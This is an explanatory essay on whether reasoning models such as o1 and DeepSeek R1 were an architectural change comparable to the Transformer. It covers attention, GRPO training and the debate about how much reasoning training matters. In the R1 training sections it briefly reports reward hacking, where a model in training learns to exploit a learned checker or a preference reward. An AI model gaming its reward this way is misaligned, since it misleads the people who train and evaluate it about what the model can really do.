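# Were reasoning models the largest change in AI architecture since the Transformer?

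## The claim about reasoning models and the terms it uses

A reasoning model is a language model trained to work through a problem in writing before it answers. Researchers call the intermediate text a chain of thought. OpenAI released the first such model, o1, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed about four months later with R1, which showed users its chain of thought in real time. By mid-2026 the leading developers had built the method into their general-purpose models, often with a setting for how much the model reasons. Some writers call reasoning models the largest change in AI architecture since the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that nearly all large language models still use.

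Sources word the claim in different ways. *The Paradigm Shift*, an undated newsletter essay from the time of OpenAI's later model o3, refers to the field's "most profound structural transformation since the advent of the transformer" and to an "architectural pivot". Takshashila's *Paradigms Shift in LLMs and Compute* (January 2026) lists OpenAI's o-series among the "architectures" leading a new generation of AI. Chain of Thought's *Reasoning Models* (June 2026), a glossary entry, appears under the heading "Model Architecture", although its definition mentions only training and extra computation. Popular pages like these are evidence of little besides how people talk. The newsletter essay also describes o3 as a dense Transformer that OpenAI optimized through large-scale reinforcement learning. That is the old architecture with new training, which undercuts the essay's phrase "architectural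 pivot".

Almost a year after o1 came out, the research group Epoch AI made a similar but more careful comparison. Its *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* calls reasoning training a "major algorithmic innovation", plausibly larger than the Transformer, at least on the benchmarks it examined. An algorithmic innovation can be any better method for building or running a model, so the term could apply whether or not the network changed. Sceptics say it did not change, and "No architectural change" is the first of their counterpoints in an explainer by the newsletter Turing Post (2025). A more recent position is that the real change of architecture is only now under way. It draws on reports of a modification to the network itself, such as Kahn's *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model* (2026).

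Whether the claim is about architecture or algorithms determines which advances reasoning models should be compared with. If only architectures count, there are fairly few rivals since 2017. They include designs such as the mixture of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of the network's many parallel sub-networks. If any algorithmic advance counts, the rivals are much stronger. They include the large-scale pre-training behind GPT-3 and the training on human ratings, which *What exactly are “reasoning” and “thinking” models?* directly ties to the success of ChatGPT. A writer who says "architecture" but cites gains from training is comparing reasoning models only with the weaker rivals, while relying on evidence that isn't about architecture.

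The two words also require different evidence. Anyone can check whether two networks differ in design by comparing their descriptions, but the size of an algorithmic advance has to be measured, and the result can vary between benchmarks.

### What the Transformer replaced

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a series of layers. Each layer applies the same kind of arithmetic using its own weights, the numbers that training adjusts. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program running the model picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

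Before 2017, neural networks for language were usually recurrent. They read a text one token at a time and updated a running summary, called the hidden state. The hidden state at position *t* depends on the token at *t* and the hidden state at *t* − 1, so the network retains information from the start of a long sentence only if every later update preserves it.

Training made this even harder, because a recurrent network learns from a mistake by sending an error signal back through all the earlier steps, and the signal tends to fade on the way. *Long Short-Term Memory* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) addressed the problem with a unit that keeps the error signal at constant strength and gates that learn when to open and close access to the unit. The resulting network, the LSTM, could connect events more than 1,000 steps apart. Twenty years later, LSTMs and their relatives were still the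 standard choice for translation and language modelling.

Recurrent networks were slow to train. The state at step 500 depends on the state at step 499, so a chip that can do thousands of calculations at once leaves much of its capacity unused. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) removed the recurrence and kept attention, which earlier networks had mostly used as an add-on.

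Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, explains attention with the sentence "I arrived at the bank after crossing the river". A recurrent network has to process every word between "bank" and "river" before it can tell which kind of bank is meant. A Transformer compares "bank" with every other word directly. Each comparison yields a score, and the scores become weights in an average of all the words' vectors. If "river" scores high, its vector contributes heavily to the new vector for "bank". A small feed-forward network then processes the result at each position separately, and the next layer repeats these steps on the output.

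In the mathematics, each token's vector gives rise to three others: a query, a key and a value. Stacking these for all tokens into matrices *Q*, *K* and *V*, Vaswani's team defined attention as

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Multiplying *Q* and *K* scores every token against every other. Dividing by the square root of *d*ₖ, the length of a key, keeps the scores from growing so large that they hinder training. The softmax function turns each row of scores into positive weights that add up to one, and multiplying these weights by *V* gives the weighted average. The original model ran eight such calculations in parallel in each layer, so that each could pick up different relations between words. It had six layers to process the source sentence and six to produce the translation. Later language models such as the GPT series keep only the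 half that produces text, in which a token can attend to earlier tokens but not later ones.

Attention allows more work to be done in parallel. For a text of *n* tokens, a recurrent layer needs about *n* sequential operations, while an attention layer needs a constant number. However, comparing every token with every other takes work that grows with the square of *n*. This trade-off was worthwhile for the sentences in translation tests. The larger model of Vaswani and colleagues beat the best previous English-to-German results by more than two points on BLEU, the standard score for translation quality, and Uszkoreit said training was up to ten times faster. During training, the network can process all positions at once because the whole text is already there. When the model writes, it must finish each token before starting the next, a limit that matters a good deal for reasoning models.

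Transformers train efficiently enough for developers to use enormous amounts of text. This first and longest stage of training is called pre-training. The model predicts the next token in a passage, and training then adjusts its weights slightly to make the actual next token more likely. The result is a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but makes a poor assistant because, as Breunig points out, it may respond to a question by continuing the text. Further training makes it able to converse.

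### Design, training and use

In machine learning, a network's architecture is the fixed pattern of operations that turns its input into its output. "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, describes the layers and the attention formula under "Model Architecture", and the data, the hardware and the method for adjusting the weights under "Training". How people run the finished model is separate from both. Much of the confusion about reasoning models comes from using "architecture" to mean all three.

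Looping is an example of a change to the design. In an ordinary Transformer, a token's vector goes through each layer once. A looped Transformer sends it through the same layers more than once before producing a token. Raschka's *GPT-6 Astra, Looped Transformers, and Hidden Reasoning* describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, a small open model from July 2026 that runs its 22 layers twice, so it applies 44 layers using 22 sets of weights. A diagram of that network has an extra arrow for the loop, and a program written for the ordinary version would compute the wrong thing.

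A change to training alters a model's weights but not its architecture. In reasoning training, for example, developers have a model attempt problems, score what it writes, and adjust the weights to make high-scoring chains of thought more likely.

A change to use alters neither the diagram nor the weights. For example, early chatbot users found that adding "Think step by step!" to a question often produced a better answer. Breunig shows this working on Mistral Small 3.1, which is not a reasoning model, and reports that a similar prompt raised Llama 3.2's performance on a set of *Jeopardy!* questions by 14%. With the added prompt, the same model produced more text, and each new token could draw on the text already there.

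OpenAI trained o1 to reason at length and then let it use far more computation on each question. Researchers call the computation used to answer questions test-time compute, to distinguish it from the compute used in training. Epoch AI warns that the effects of the two are hard to separate, because reasoning models improve partly through the training and partly through the longer answers it encourages.

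Product names are also ambiguous. "o3" can refer to a set of weights, the recipe used to produce them, or a service that decides how long to let the model run. Turing Post describes o3-pro as running several chains of thought in parallel and choosing among the answers. This system is built around the network, and software engineers might reasonably call the whole system an architecture. But comparing it with the 2017 Transformer would then mean comparing a complete product with a network design, and it is unclear what "largest" would measure.

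### What "paradigm" means

Writers who avoid "architecture" often use "paradigm shift", a phrase that the historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn made famous in *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* explains that, for Kuhn, adherence to a paradigm drives science in ordinary times, and one of its functions is to give scientists puzzles to solve. *Quo Vadis, HCOMP?* (2025), a review of research on crowdsourcing, describes how, in Kuhn's account, a field begins without a shared framework and then settles into "normal science" under a dominant one. If a crisis arises that the framework cannot resolve, a revolution may replace it with a new paradigm.

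Kuhn himself used the word "paradigm" loosely. A Routledge guide to his book lists three senses, the broadest of which covers the theory, values and goals that direct a scientist's daily work. Kuhn later called this the "disciplinary matrix". The guide also notes that he was writing about natural sciences such as physics and geology, and did not see the same pattern in the social sciences. The pattern may not fit a branch of engineering, where one method can replace another because it is cheaper.

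AI researchers use "paradigm shift" loosely, mostly to describe a change they consider important. *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (2023) stays fairly close to Kuhn. It defines a paradigm as the theories and methods that a community accepts as a guide to inquiry, and counts large pre-trained models as a new one. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) applies the word "paradigm" to the symbolic and statistical approaches that divided early language processing, though Kuhn would take coexisting rival schools as a sign that a field had no paradigm yet. The crowdsourcing review, right after summarizing Kuhn, says that prompting pre-trained models "brought paradigm shifts". Even Epoch AI, which is careful about architecture, calls reasoning "more of a general paradigm shift" than earlier improvements made after pre-training. If all these changes counted, language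 AI would have had a revolution every two or three years, which is hard to reconcile with Kuhn's long periods of normal science.

### Six tests of a shift

The claim about reasoning models combines two judgements, that they were a change in architecture and that no change since 2017 was larger. No single measurement can settle both. The six tests below separate what people might mean by the claim, and an innovation can pass some and fail others. The word "architecture" requires a change of structure. Savings in compute, a faster pace and new abilities bear on the size of the change, and the abandonment of older methods comes closest to what Kuhn described.

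1. The network's structure changes. The comparison is between the operations that carry input to output, leaving aside the values of the weights. A practical version: if an engineer can run the new model by loading its weights into the old model's program, the structure is the same.

2. The system can compute something it could not compute before. This concerns limits that no amount of training removes. Some problems seem to need many steps in strict sequence, and a network with a fixed number of layers offers only so many per token. Researchers call the number of steps that must follow one another the serial depth. To pass, a new system has to handle a class of problems that the old one could not handle with any setting of its weights. A better score is not enough, since the old system may have had the capacity and lacked the training.

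3. Much less compute buys the same result. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain: the factor by which training compute would have to grow to match an innovation's benefit without the innovation. If the older method would need ten times the training compute to reach the same score, the gain is 10. The figure depends on the benchmark. It can also flatter a method that saves computation in training and spends it again on every answer.

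4. The pace of progress changes. A single jump raises the trend line once and leaves its slope as it was. Passing this test takes a steeper slope that lasts, and some reason to credit the innovation instead of, say, larger budgets in the same years.

5. New abilities appear. The new models solve problems that earlier ones could not solve even with many attempts. Suppose an old model finds the right answer once in a hundred tries and a new one finds it nearly every time. For a user that may be the whole difference between a toy and a tool, but it is a gain in reliability, and the ability was already there.

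6. The field abandons the old way. Researchers stop building on the earlier method and new work no longer assumes it. Wide adoption does not suffice, because a technique can spread to every laboratory as an addition to what was there before. This is also the slowest test to read, since researchers do sometimes go back to a method they had given up.

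## How reasoning training works and what it leaves unchanged

The first test is whether reasoning models changed the structure of language models, and the answer depends on how developers turned an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. Several of the techniques they used were at least two years old when OpenAI released o1, and the earliest involved no training.

### From prompting to o1

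In 2022 a Google team led by Jason Wei put a few examples with worked steps before a question and found that large models then wrote out their own steps and solved more problems. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues got a similar effect that year using only the instruction "Let's think step by step".

In 2022, Eric Zelikman and colleagues moved the idea into training with STaR, short for Self-Taught Reasoner. They had a model write a chain of thought and an answer for every question in a training set, threw away the chains that ended in a wrong answer, trained the model on the rest, and repeated the process. When the model got a question wrong, they showed it the correct answer as a hint and had it write a chain of thought leading to that answer. The method spared them from collecting thousands of human-written solutions. But STaR would also keep a chain of thought that reached the right answer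 through bad reasoning.

Other researchers tried to fix that weakness by checking individual steps. In 2023 an OpenAI team collected about 800,000 human judgements of steps in model-written maths solutions and used them to train a second network, called a process reward model. This network was more reliable at picking a good solution from many attempts than a network trained only on final answers.

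OpenAI's release announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), attributes o1's performance to large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a system tries things, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Its main evidence was results on the AIME, a 15-question exam for strong American high-school mathematicians. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 problems on average (a table in the same announcement gives 9.3%). With one attempt per problem, o1 solved 74%. Taking the most common of 64 answers raised this to 83%, and using a learned scoring function to choose among 1,000 raised it to 93%. In simulated programming contests, o1 ranked in the 89th percentile of human competitors and GPT-4o in the 11th. The gain was much smaller on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where the score rose from 88.0% to 90.8%. On some language tasks, human raters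 did not prefer o1-preview, the early version OpenAI released first, to GPT-4o.

The announcement also contains two plots that shaped much of the later discussion. They show o1's AIME accuracy rising steadily with training compute and with test-time compute. Both compute axes are logarithmic, so each equal gain in accuracy requires multiplying the compute. OpenAI gave no compute figures, so readers can't tell how large that multiple was.

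OpenAI describes the training curve as the effect of more reinforcement learning. Both curves therefore show the effects of the new method, and neither shows what a larger base model would have contributed. Romero (2024), in *OpenAI o1*, misread the training curve as showing the old approach, in which more pre-training produces a better model. His description of o1 as an enhanced form of a two-year-old technique is better supported. *OpenAI o1 results*, from ARC Prize, the organization behind a well-known reasoning benchmark, similarly describes o1 as "think step by step" applied in both training and use.

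OpenAI did not publish the details. Users saw a summary instead of the real chain of thought, although they could see how many tokens the chain contained, as *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) points out. Outsiders had to guess at the rest. *OpenR* (2024), an early open-source attempt to reproduce o1, relied partly on checking individual steps. *Scaling of Search and Learning* (2024) proposed a roadmap that included searching through candidate solutions and using "dense" rewards, which give feedback during the solution as well as at the end. A month later, DeepSeek matched o1's AIME score without search or dense rewards, so neither was needed to reach that score, though OpenAI may have used them.

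### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero

DeepSeek published its method in January 2025 in *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). *Nature* published a version that September as *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025). The simplest form of the method produced R1-Zero, a research model that came before R1.

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts base model that has 671 billion weights and uses about 37 billion of them for each token. Developers normally fine-tune a base model on human-written answers before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek skipped that stage because written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts that led to them, and a model that imitates those solutions might never try checking or reconsidering its own work.

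Training then repeats a short cycle. A program inserts a question into a template with instructions to write the reasoning first and the answer second, with markers around each. The model answers the same question 16 times. The attempts differ, sometimes starting in the first line, because the program picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities.

Next, the program checks every attempt automatically, comparing mathematical answers with known solutions and running code against tests. This check determines the verifiable reward, which Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek’s AI models* explains is 1 for a correct attempt and 0 for an incorrect one. A second reward, with the same weight, encourages the model to use the markers properly. The checks limit what the model can practise on. DeepSeek's reasoning data included 26,000 maths questions, 17,000 coding questions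 and many science and logic puzzles, but no mathematical proofs, because their correctness was too hard to determine.

The reward depends only on the result, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a flawless derivation. DeepSeek had tried process reward models and gave three reasons for dropping them. First, steps in general reasoning are hard to define. Second, judging whether a step is right is difficult, since automatic labels may be poor and human labels don't scale. Third, a model under training can learn to write text that a learned checker scores highly even though it is incorrect, which researchers call reward hacking. Fixed rules are much harder to exploit, but they work only where an answer has a definite check.

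Finally, the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely, and the cycle starts again with new questions. Each training step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, so the 10,400 steps produced about 5.3 million attempts. The run used 512 Nvidia H800 chips for roughly 198 hours. DeepSeek put the cost at $202,000 at rental rates, excluding the base model.

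### The GRPO objective

The algorithm that adjusts the weights is Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. DeepSeek had introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), seven months before o1 came out. For a question *q*, the model produces a group of *G* answers *o*₁ to *o*_G, which receive rewards *r*₁ to *r*_G. GRPO first turns each reward into an advantage:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

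The advantage measures how much better or worse an answer did than the others in its group. Suppose the model answers a question 8 times and gets it right twice, with the markers in order every time. The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Then

$$A_{\text{correct}}=\frac{1-0.25}{0.433}\approx 1.73,\qquad A_{\text{wrong}}=\frac{0-0.25}{0.433}\approx -0.58$$

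Each of the two correct answers gets a large positive advantage, which makes it more likely, and each of the six wrong ones gets a smaller negative advantage, which makes it less likely. The eight advantages add up to zero. If the model later gets 7 out of 8 right, each correct answer has an advantage of only 0.38, while the one failure gets −2.65. Training therefore gives more weight to each answer with the rarer outcome. When all eight answers are right, or all eight wrong, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

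The weights θ are then adjusted to increase the objective

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)\Big)\right],\qquad \rho_i=\frac{\pi_\theta(o_i\mid q)}{\pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(o_i\mid q)}$$

The symbol 𝔼 stands for an average over questions and sampled answers, and the sum averages over one group. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions. Here the policy π is the language model, and π_θ(*o*ᵢ | *q*) is the probability that it writes answer *o*ᵢ to question *q*. This probability is the product of the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

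The ratio ρᵢ is that probability under the current weights divided by the probability under the older weights that produced the answer. The two probabilities differ because DeepSeek collected 8,192 answers at a time and used them in 16 batches, updating the weights after each batch. If an answer has become 10% more likely since the model generated it, ρᵢ is 1.1. The objective multiplies ρᵢ by the advantage, so it rises when good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely.

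The clip function, together with the minimum, limits how much any one answer can contribute. Once a correct answer's ratio exceeds 1 + ε, making the answer still more likely no longer raises the objective. When ε is below 1, a similar limit applies to making wrong answers less likely. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in the first reinforcement learning stage of R1, so the limit took effect only when a correct answer had become 11 times as likely. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that smaller values cut off the learning signal for too many tokens, while larger ones could make training unstable.

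The last term penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, π_ref. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*_KL, measures how much the two models' probabilities differ and is zero when they agree. DeepSeek set the penalty's weight, β, to just 0.001 and replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so R1-Zero could move a long way from its starting point in small stages.

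An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), needs a second network, often about as large as the model, to estimate the finished answer's score from a partial answer. That is difficult when the model may reverse its reasoning later in the answer. GRPO instead uses the group's average score as its baseline, which saves memory and computation. In DeepSeek's comparison on a 16-billion-weight model, PPO came close to GRPO's maths scores after careful tuning, which suggests that GRPO mainly made training easier to run and reduced the computing resources it needed.

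Apart from the limit and the penalty, the update is much like pre-training, but the tokens come from the model's own answers and become more or less likely in proportion to the advantage. STaR is close to a special case in which correct answers count as 1 and wrong answers as 0. Every token in a correct answer gets the same credit, including those in a false start. Useful steps end up with more credit only because they appear more often in correct answers over many samples.

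The base model has to succeed at least occasionally, because it can't learn from a group of attempts that all fail. DeepSeek's first attempts, on models with 7 billion and 16 billion weights, did not meaningfully improve AIME results, and gains appeared only with larger models. Size was not the only factor, since a 7-billion-weight model already specialized in mathematics later reached 22.3% through the same kind of training, compared with 7.9% for its conventionally trained counterpart. Researchers disagree about whether such training creates abilities or draws out existing ones.

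### What happened during training

During training, R1-Zero's single-attempt accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. With a majority vote among 16 answers, it reached 86.7%. On a separate set of maths problems, accuracy at the hardest of five levels rose from about 55% to 90%.

The starting figure of 15.6% makes the effect of reasoning training look somewhat larger than it was, because it comes from a base model with no further training. DeepSeek had also turned V3-Base into an ordinary assistant, DeepSeek-V3, which scored 39.2%. The gap between 39.2% and 77.9% is a better measure of what reasoning training achieved beyond the usual methods, and it is still very large. Leaked test questions are unlikely to explain it, since R1 later solved 75% of the 2025 exam, which appeared after its training.

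Answers also grew longer throughout the run, until R1-Zero was writing thousands of tokens for a problem. The reward did not depend on length, but longer answers were right more often, so training reinforced them. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" became five to seven times as frequent. "Wait" hardly appeared early on, then spiked after step 8,000. *DeepSeek-R1* calls one such passage, in which the model interrupts its own algebra to start again, an "aha moment".

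The paper says the growth in length came "solely" from within the model, which is a slight overstatement. At step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an answer from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and it reports that both length and accuracy jumped at that point. The base model may also have been trained on similar reasoning, since DeepSeek found that some web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. However, the maths-specialized model mentioned above improved without learning from o1's output, because it came out in August 2024, a month before o1.

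R1-Zero was awkward to use because it mixed English and Chinese within one chain of thought and its reasoning was hard to follow. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and trained it in several stages. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, describes a pipeline that "alternates between SFT and RL", meaning fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first fine-tuned the model on a few thousand readable chains of thought, then applied reinforcement learning with an extra reward for staying in one language. Next, it fine-tuned the model on about 800,000 examples, most of them correct solutions that an earlier version had written. A second round of reinforcement learning also rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness.

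Most of this work went into making the model pleasant to use and better at following instructions. R1's final AIME score was 79.8%, barely above R1-Zero's, but its score for following precise instructions rose from 46.6% to 83.3%. The first fine-tuning stage lowered the AIME score to 59.0%, and reinforcement learning then restored it. DeepSeek used rewards based on human preferences only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. R1's first-person reasoning style also came from the examples DeepSeek chose, and *DeepSeek-R1* warns readers not to take it as a sign of human-like intelligence.

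### What changed between the base model and R1

None of these stages added a layer, removed one or rerouted anything between them. The table compares the base model with the finished product.

| Feature | DeepSeek-V3-Base | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | Transformer layers with a mixture of experts | Same |
| Attention | Multi-head latent attention, a version designed for efficient use | Same |
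| Number of weights | 671 billion, of which 37 billion per token | Same |
| Form of output | One token at a time | Same |
| Values of the weights | Set by pre-training | Adjusted by fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
| Length of output on hard problems | Shorter | Often thousands of tokens of reasoning before the answer |
| Cost of an answer | Lower | Higher, roughly in line with length |

Researchers who use the models describe them the same way. *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE*, a study using medical exam questions, notes that R1 has V3's architecture but a different training pipeline. Software that runs V3-Base can therefore also run R1, so R1 fails the first test.

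DeepSeek also transferred R1's reasoning to other companies' networks by fine-tuning several of Alibaba's Qwen models and Meta's Llama models on the 800,000 examples from R1's training, without reinforcement learning. An 8-billion-weight Llama then solved 50.4% of the 2024 AIME problems and a 70-billion-weight version solved 70.0%, both far above GPT-4o. *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification*, which used the 8-billion-weight model, describes it as a standard Transformer with 32 layers and adds that reinforcement learning is not an architectural component. Long reasoning therefore does not require a special network, since training an ordinary one on text was enough.

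The evidence for o1 is weaker because OpenAI has not published its design. OpenAI could also have changed the network, even though R1's results show that it did not need to.

The changes at the bottom of the table are the ones users notice. On a set of 2024 competition problems, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 reasoning tokens and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o wrote 711 tokens and solved 24.7%. Computation grows somewhat faster than length because each new token has more earlier ones to attend to. R1 adjusts how much it writes to the difficulty of the problem, from under 100 tokens for sums like 1 + 1 to over 18,000 for the hardest problems, although Guo and colleagues acknowledge that it still overthinks some easy questions. Developers using o1 also had to pay for reasoning tokens that OpenAI did not let them read, as Romero complained.

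Reinforcement learning made R1's additional tokens useful; extra computation alone does not explain the difference. When DeepSeek gave GPT-4o 64 attempts at each AIME problem and took the most common answer, its score rose only from 9.3% to 13.4%. Those attempts were independent, whereas R1 can go back and correct an earlier step within a single attempt.

### The recipe in 2026

A researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) called R1 "quite influential" on that year's work in reinforcement learning. The core of R1's training recipe was still in use in April 2026, when *Scaling Reasoning Tokens via RL and Parallel Thinking* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) described how a ByteDance team trained a 36-billion-weight model for programming contests. The team sampled 32 solutions per problem, ran each against tests, and updated the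 weights with GRPO.

As training went on, the model's solutions grew longer, and its accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of their length. Zhang and colleagues treat this as a pattern in their own experiments, not a general law. It resembles OpenAI's curves, and in both cases steady gains require ever larger increases in computation. When solutions averaged about 100,000 tokens, one training step took about four hours on 256 Nvidia A100 chips. Much of that time comes from attention, whose computation grows quadratically with the length of the text. This is an old weakness of the Transformer, and reasoning training has made it considerably worse.

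One response is to train under a token budget. The budget is usually a hard limit, and ByteDance's was 90,000 tokens. A correct solution earned the full reward whether it used 20,000 tokens or 89,000, but earned nothing if it went over the limit. The team replaced the fixed limit with one drawn at random between 60,000 and 90,000 for each solution, so a correct solution of 75,000 tokens has an even chance of fitting and earns half the reward on average. Wrong solutions earn nothing at any length, so the model isn't penalized for reasoning at length on problems it has not yet solved. With this change, accuracy rose more for each increase in length.

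The team also brought back a form of checking. Before training the model to write solutions, they trained it to judge about 160,000 existing ones as correct or incorrect, rewarding it when its judgment matched the test results. A model trained this way first solved about 38% of the contest problems with solutions averaging 70,000 tokens, compared with 33% for one that skipped the judging stage. Unlike the process reward models of 2023, it judged whole programs and was trained on the results of running them.

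Parallel reasoning is another way to avoid the demands of generating very long answers. In the ByteDance system, 16 copies of the process each write a solution to the problem separately, check it and revise it if the check fails, for up to 16 rounds. The system then submits the solution with the most favourable verdicts. It used an average of 7.6 million tokens per problem and outperformed OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting on 456 hard contest problems. Its single submission was correct about as often as the underlying model got at least one of 16 ordinary attempts right. The team trained the model to write, check and revise solutions, but a program outside the network runs this routine, and the network's architecture is unchanged.

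Tool use extends the chain of thought in a similar way. R1 could not use a calculator or search engine, but DeepSeek expected to fix this in the next version because it thought the training environment would not be very hard to build. OpenAI's o3, from April 2025, could already search the web and run code partway through its reasoning. The model writes a request, the surrounding software carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. Developers train this with the same reinforcement learning, and the reward still depends on the final result. They usually exclude the tool's output from the weight update because the model did not write it.

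## Three views of how large the change was

Few people who study reasoning models would deny that DeepSeek's R1 has the same network architecture as its base model, but they disagree about how much reasoning training mattered. Some rank it with the Transformer, and others see it as one more improvement in a long series. Some of the people who built these systems now think reasoning training makes up for a weakness that only a new kind of network will fix.

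### A second way to turn compute into ability

The case for ranking reasoning training with the Transformer comes mainly from Epoch AI's analysis of August 2025 and from the writer Benjamin Todd, who had argued early that year that most people were missing a new paradigm. Combined, their argument goes like this:

1. Before o1, developers improved models mainly by spending more on pre-training. Asking a model to think for longer helped a little, with sharply diminishing returns.
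2. Reasoning training made longer thinking worthwhile. Accuracy now rises steadily as developers add reinforcement learning, and again as the model spends more computation on each question.
3. The benefit was large, equal to roughly a tenfold increase in training compute by Epoch AI's estimate.
4. It was also broad, because most benchmarks improved and not only the mathematical ones.
5. The size of an innovation depends on how much it adds to what models can do, whichever part of the system changed.
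6. Reasoning training therefore belongs in the same class as the Transformer and may outrank it.

This argument relies mostly on the test of saved compute, though Todd also uses the tests of pace and new abilities. Neither his case nor Epoch AI's depends on a change to the network, so the argument is about algorithms rather than architecture.

Todd expected much more from the method because it had cost so little. One early estimate put the cost of R1's reinforcement learning at about $1 million. That is well above DeepSeek's own figure of $202,000 for R1-Zero, but far below the tens of millions that leading companies often spend on pre-training a model. Todd reasoned that these companies could raise spending on reinforcement learning a thousandfold, to $1 billion. They would not run out of practice material either, because a model can attempt 100,000 maths problems and its correct solutions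 can help train the next model. But companies can make that increase only once. After that, spending on reinforcement learning can grow no faster than their budgets, so low early costs could explain a burst of progress without implying a permanently faster pace.

The claim that the gains were broad is true of benchmarks. Of those on which Epoch AI could compare a reasoning model with an ordinary counterpart, only about a tenth showed essentially no improvement. It is less clear how far the gains extend to other work because, as Epoch AI acknowledges, benchmarks tend to consist of closed questions with easily checked answers, the kind of task that suits reasoning training best. Epoch AI did see signs that the range of tasks could widen, such as OpenAI's work on the International Mathematical Olympiad, which involved new techniques for tasks that are hard to verify.

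Łukasz Kaiser, who co-invented the Transformer and later helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, has a different argument for ranking reasoning models so high. In *Learning Powerful Models*, Kaiser (2025) compares models by their computational power, meaning how much memory and how many operations they can apply to a text. By this measure, a Transformer is more powerful than a recurrent network because its memory and its work per word both grow with the length of the text, while a recurrent network's stay fixed. Kaiser describes the past decade as an effort to make increasingly powerful models trainable, first recurrent networks, then Transformers, then reasoning models.

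He says that adding layers was not a practical substitute. Between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, he and his colleagues plotted how larger models did on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The best models solved about 35%. If the trend continued, reaching 60% would take a model with hundreds of trillions of weights, hundreds of times as many as R1 has, and the internet did not contain enough text to train it. So they looked for a way to get extra power without adding more layers.

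This is an extrapolation from a single benchmark. It is also better evidence for the value of writing out steps than for that of reinforcement learning, because prompting alone was already raising maths scores in 2022. Kaiser's ranking is based on whether a system can compute something new, which a curve of benchmark scores can't show.

### New training on an old network

In the same talk, Kaiser says that reasoning models are "deceptively simple because they're the same models", which is where the sceptics start. The most developed argument for continuity is in *The promise of reasoning models*, an essay that Epoch AI published earlier in 2025 than its comparison with the Transformer. With the point about the network added, the sceptical case is:

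1. A reasoning model is usually an ordinary Transformer that writes some text for itself before it answers.
2. The ingredients were familiar. Researchers had used reinforcement learning to master Go and StarCraft II, and had long suspected that it would also improve language models.
3. Developers could already trade training compute for test-time compute in several ways.
4. Those earlier trades did not greatly change how AI companies divided their computing power between building models and running them for customers.
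5. Reasoning models are therefore best seen as part of a longer trend in which AI systems gradually take on more tasks.

The first premise is based on the test of structure and, judging by R1, is correct. The conclusion also uses the test of whether the field abandons its old methods, since companies kept pre-training Transformers and added reasoning training afterwards. The third and fourth premises are the most original part of the argument.

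Every developer must choose how to divide compute between training a model and using it. To reach a certain score, a company can train a large model on a moderate amount of text or a smaller model on much more. The smaller model takes more compute to train than its size would suggest, but less to produce each answer. In 2023, Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI identified this as one of five methods for shifting compute between training and use. Another is distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs. Monte Carlo tree search shifts compute from training to use. A program explores many possible continuations of a partial solution and concentrates on the promising ones, so the system does better without further training but uses more compute on each problem.

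On this view, developers were already substituting compute used in running a model for compute used in training it, and o1 made that substitution more efficient. Even Todd cites an Epoch AI estimate from 2023, before any reasoning model came out, that a model thinking 100,000 times longer could match one trained with 1,000 times as much compute.

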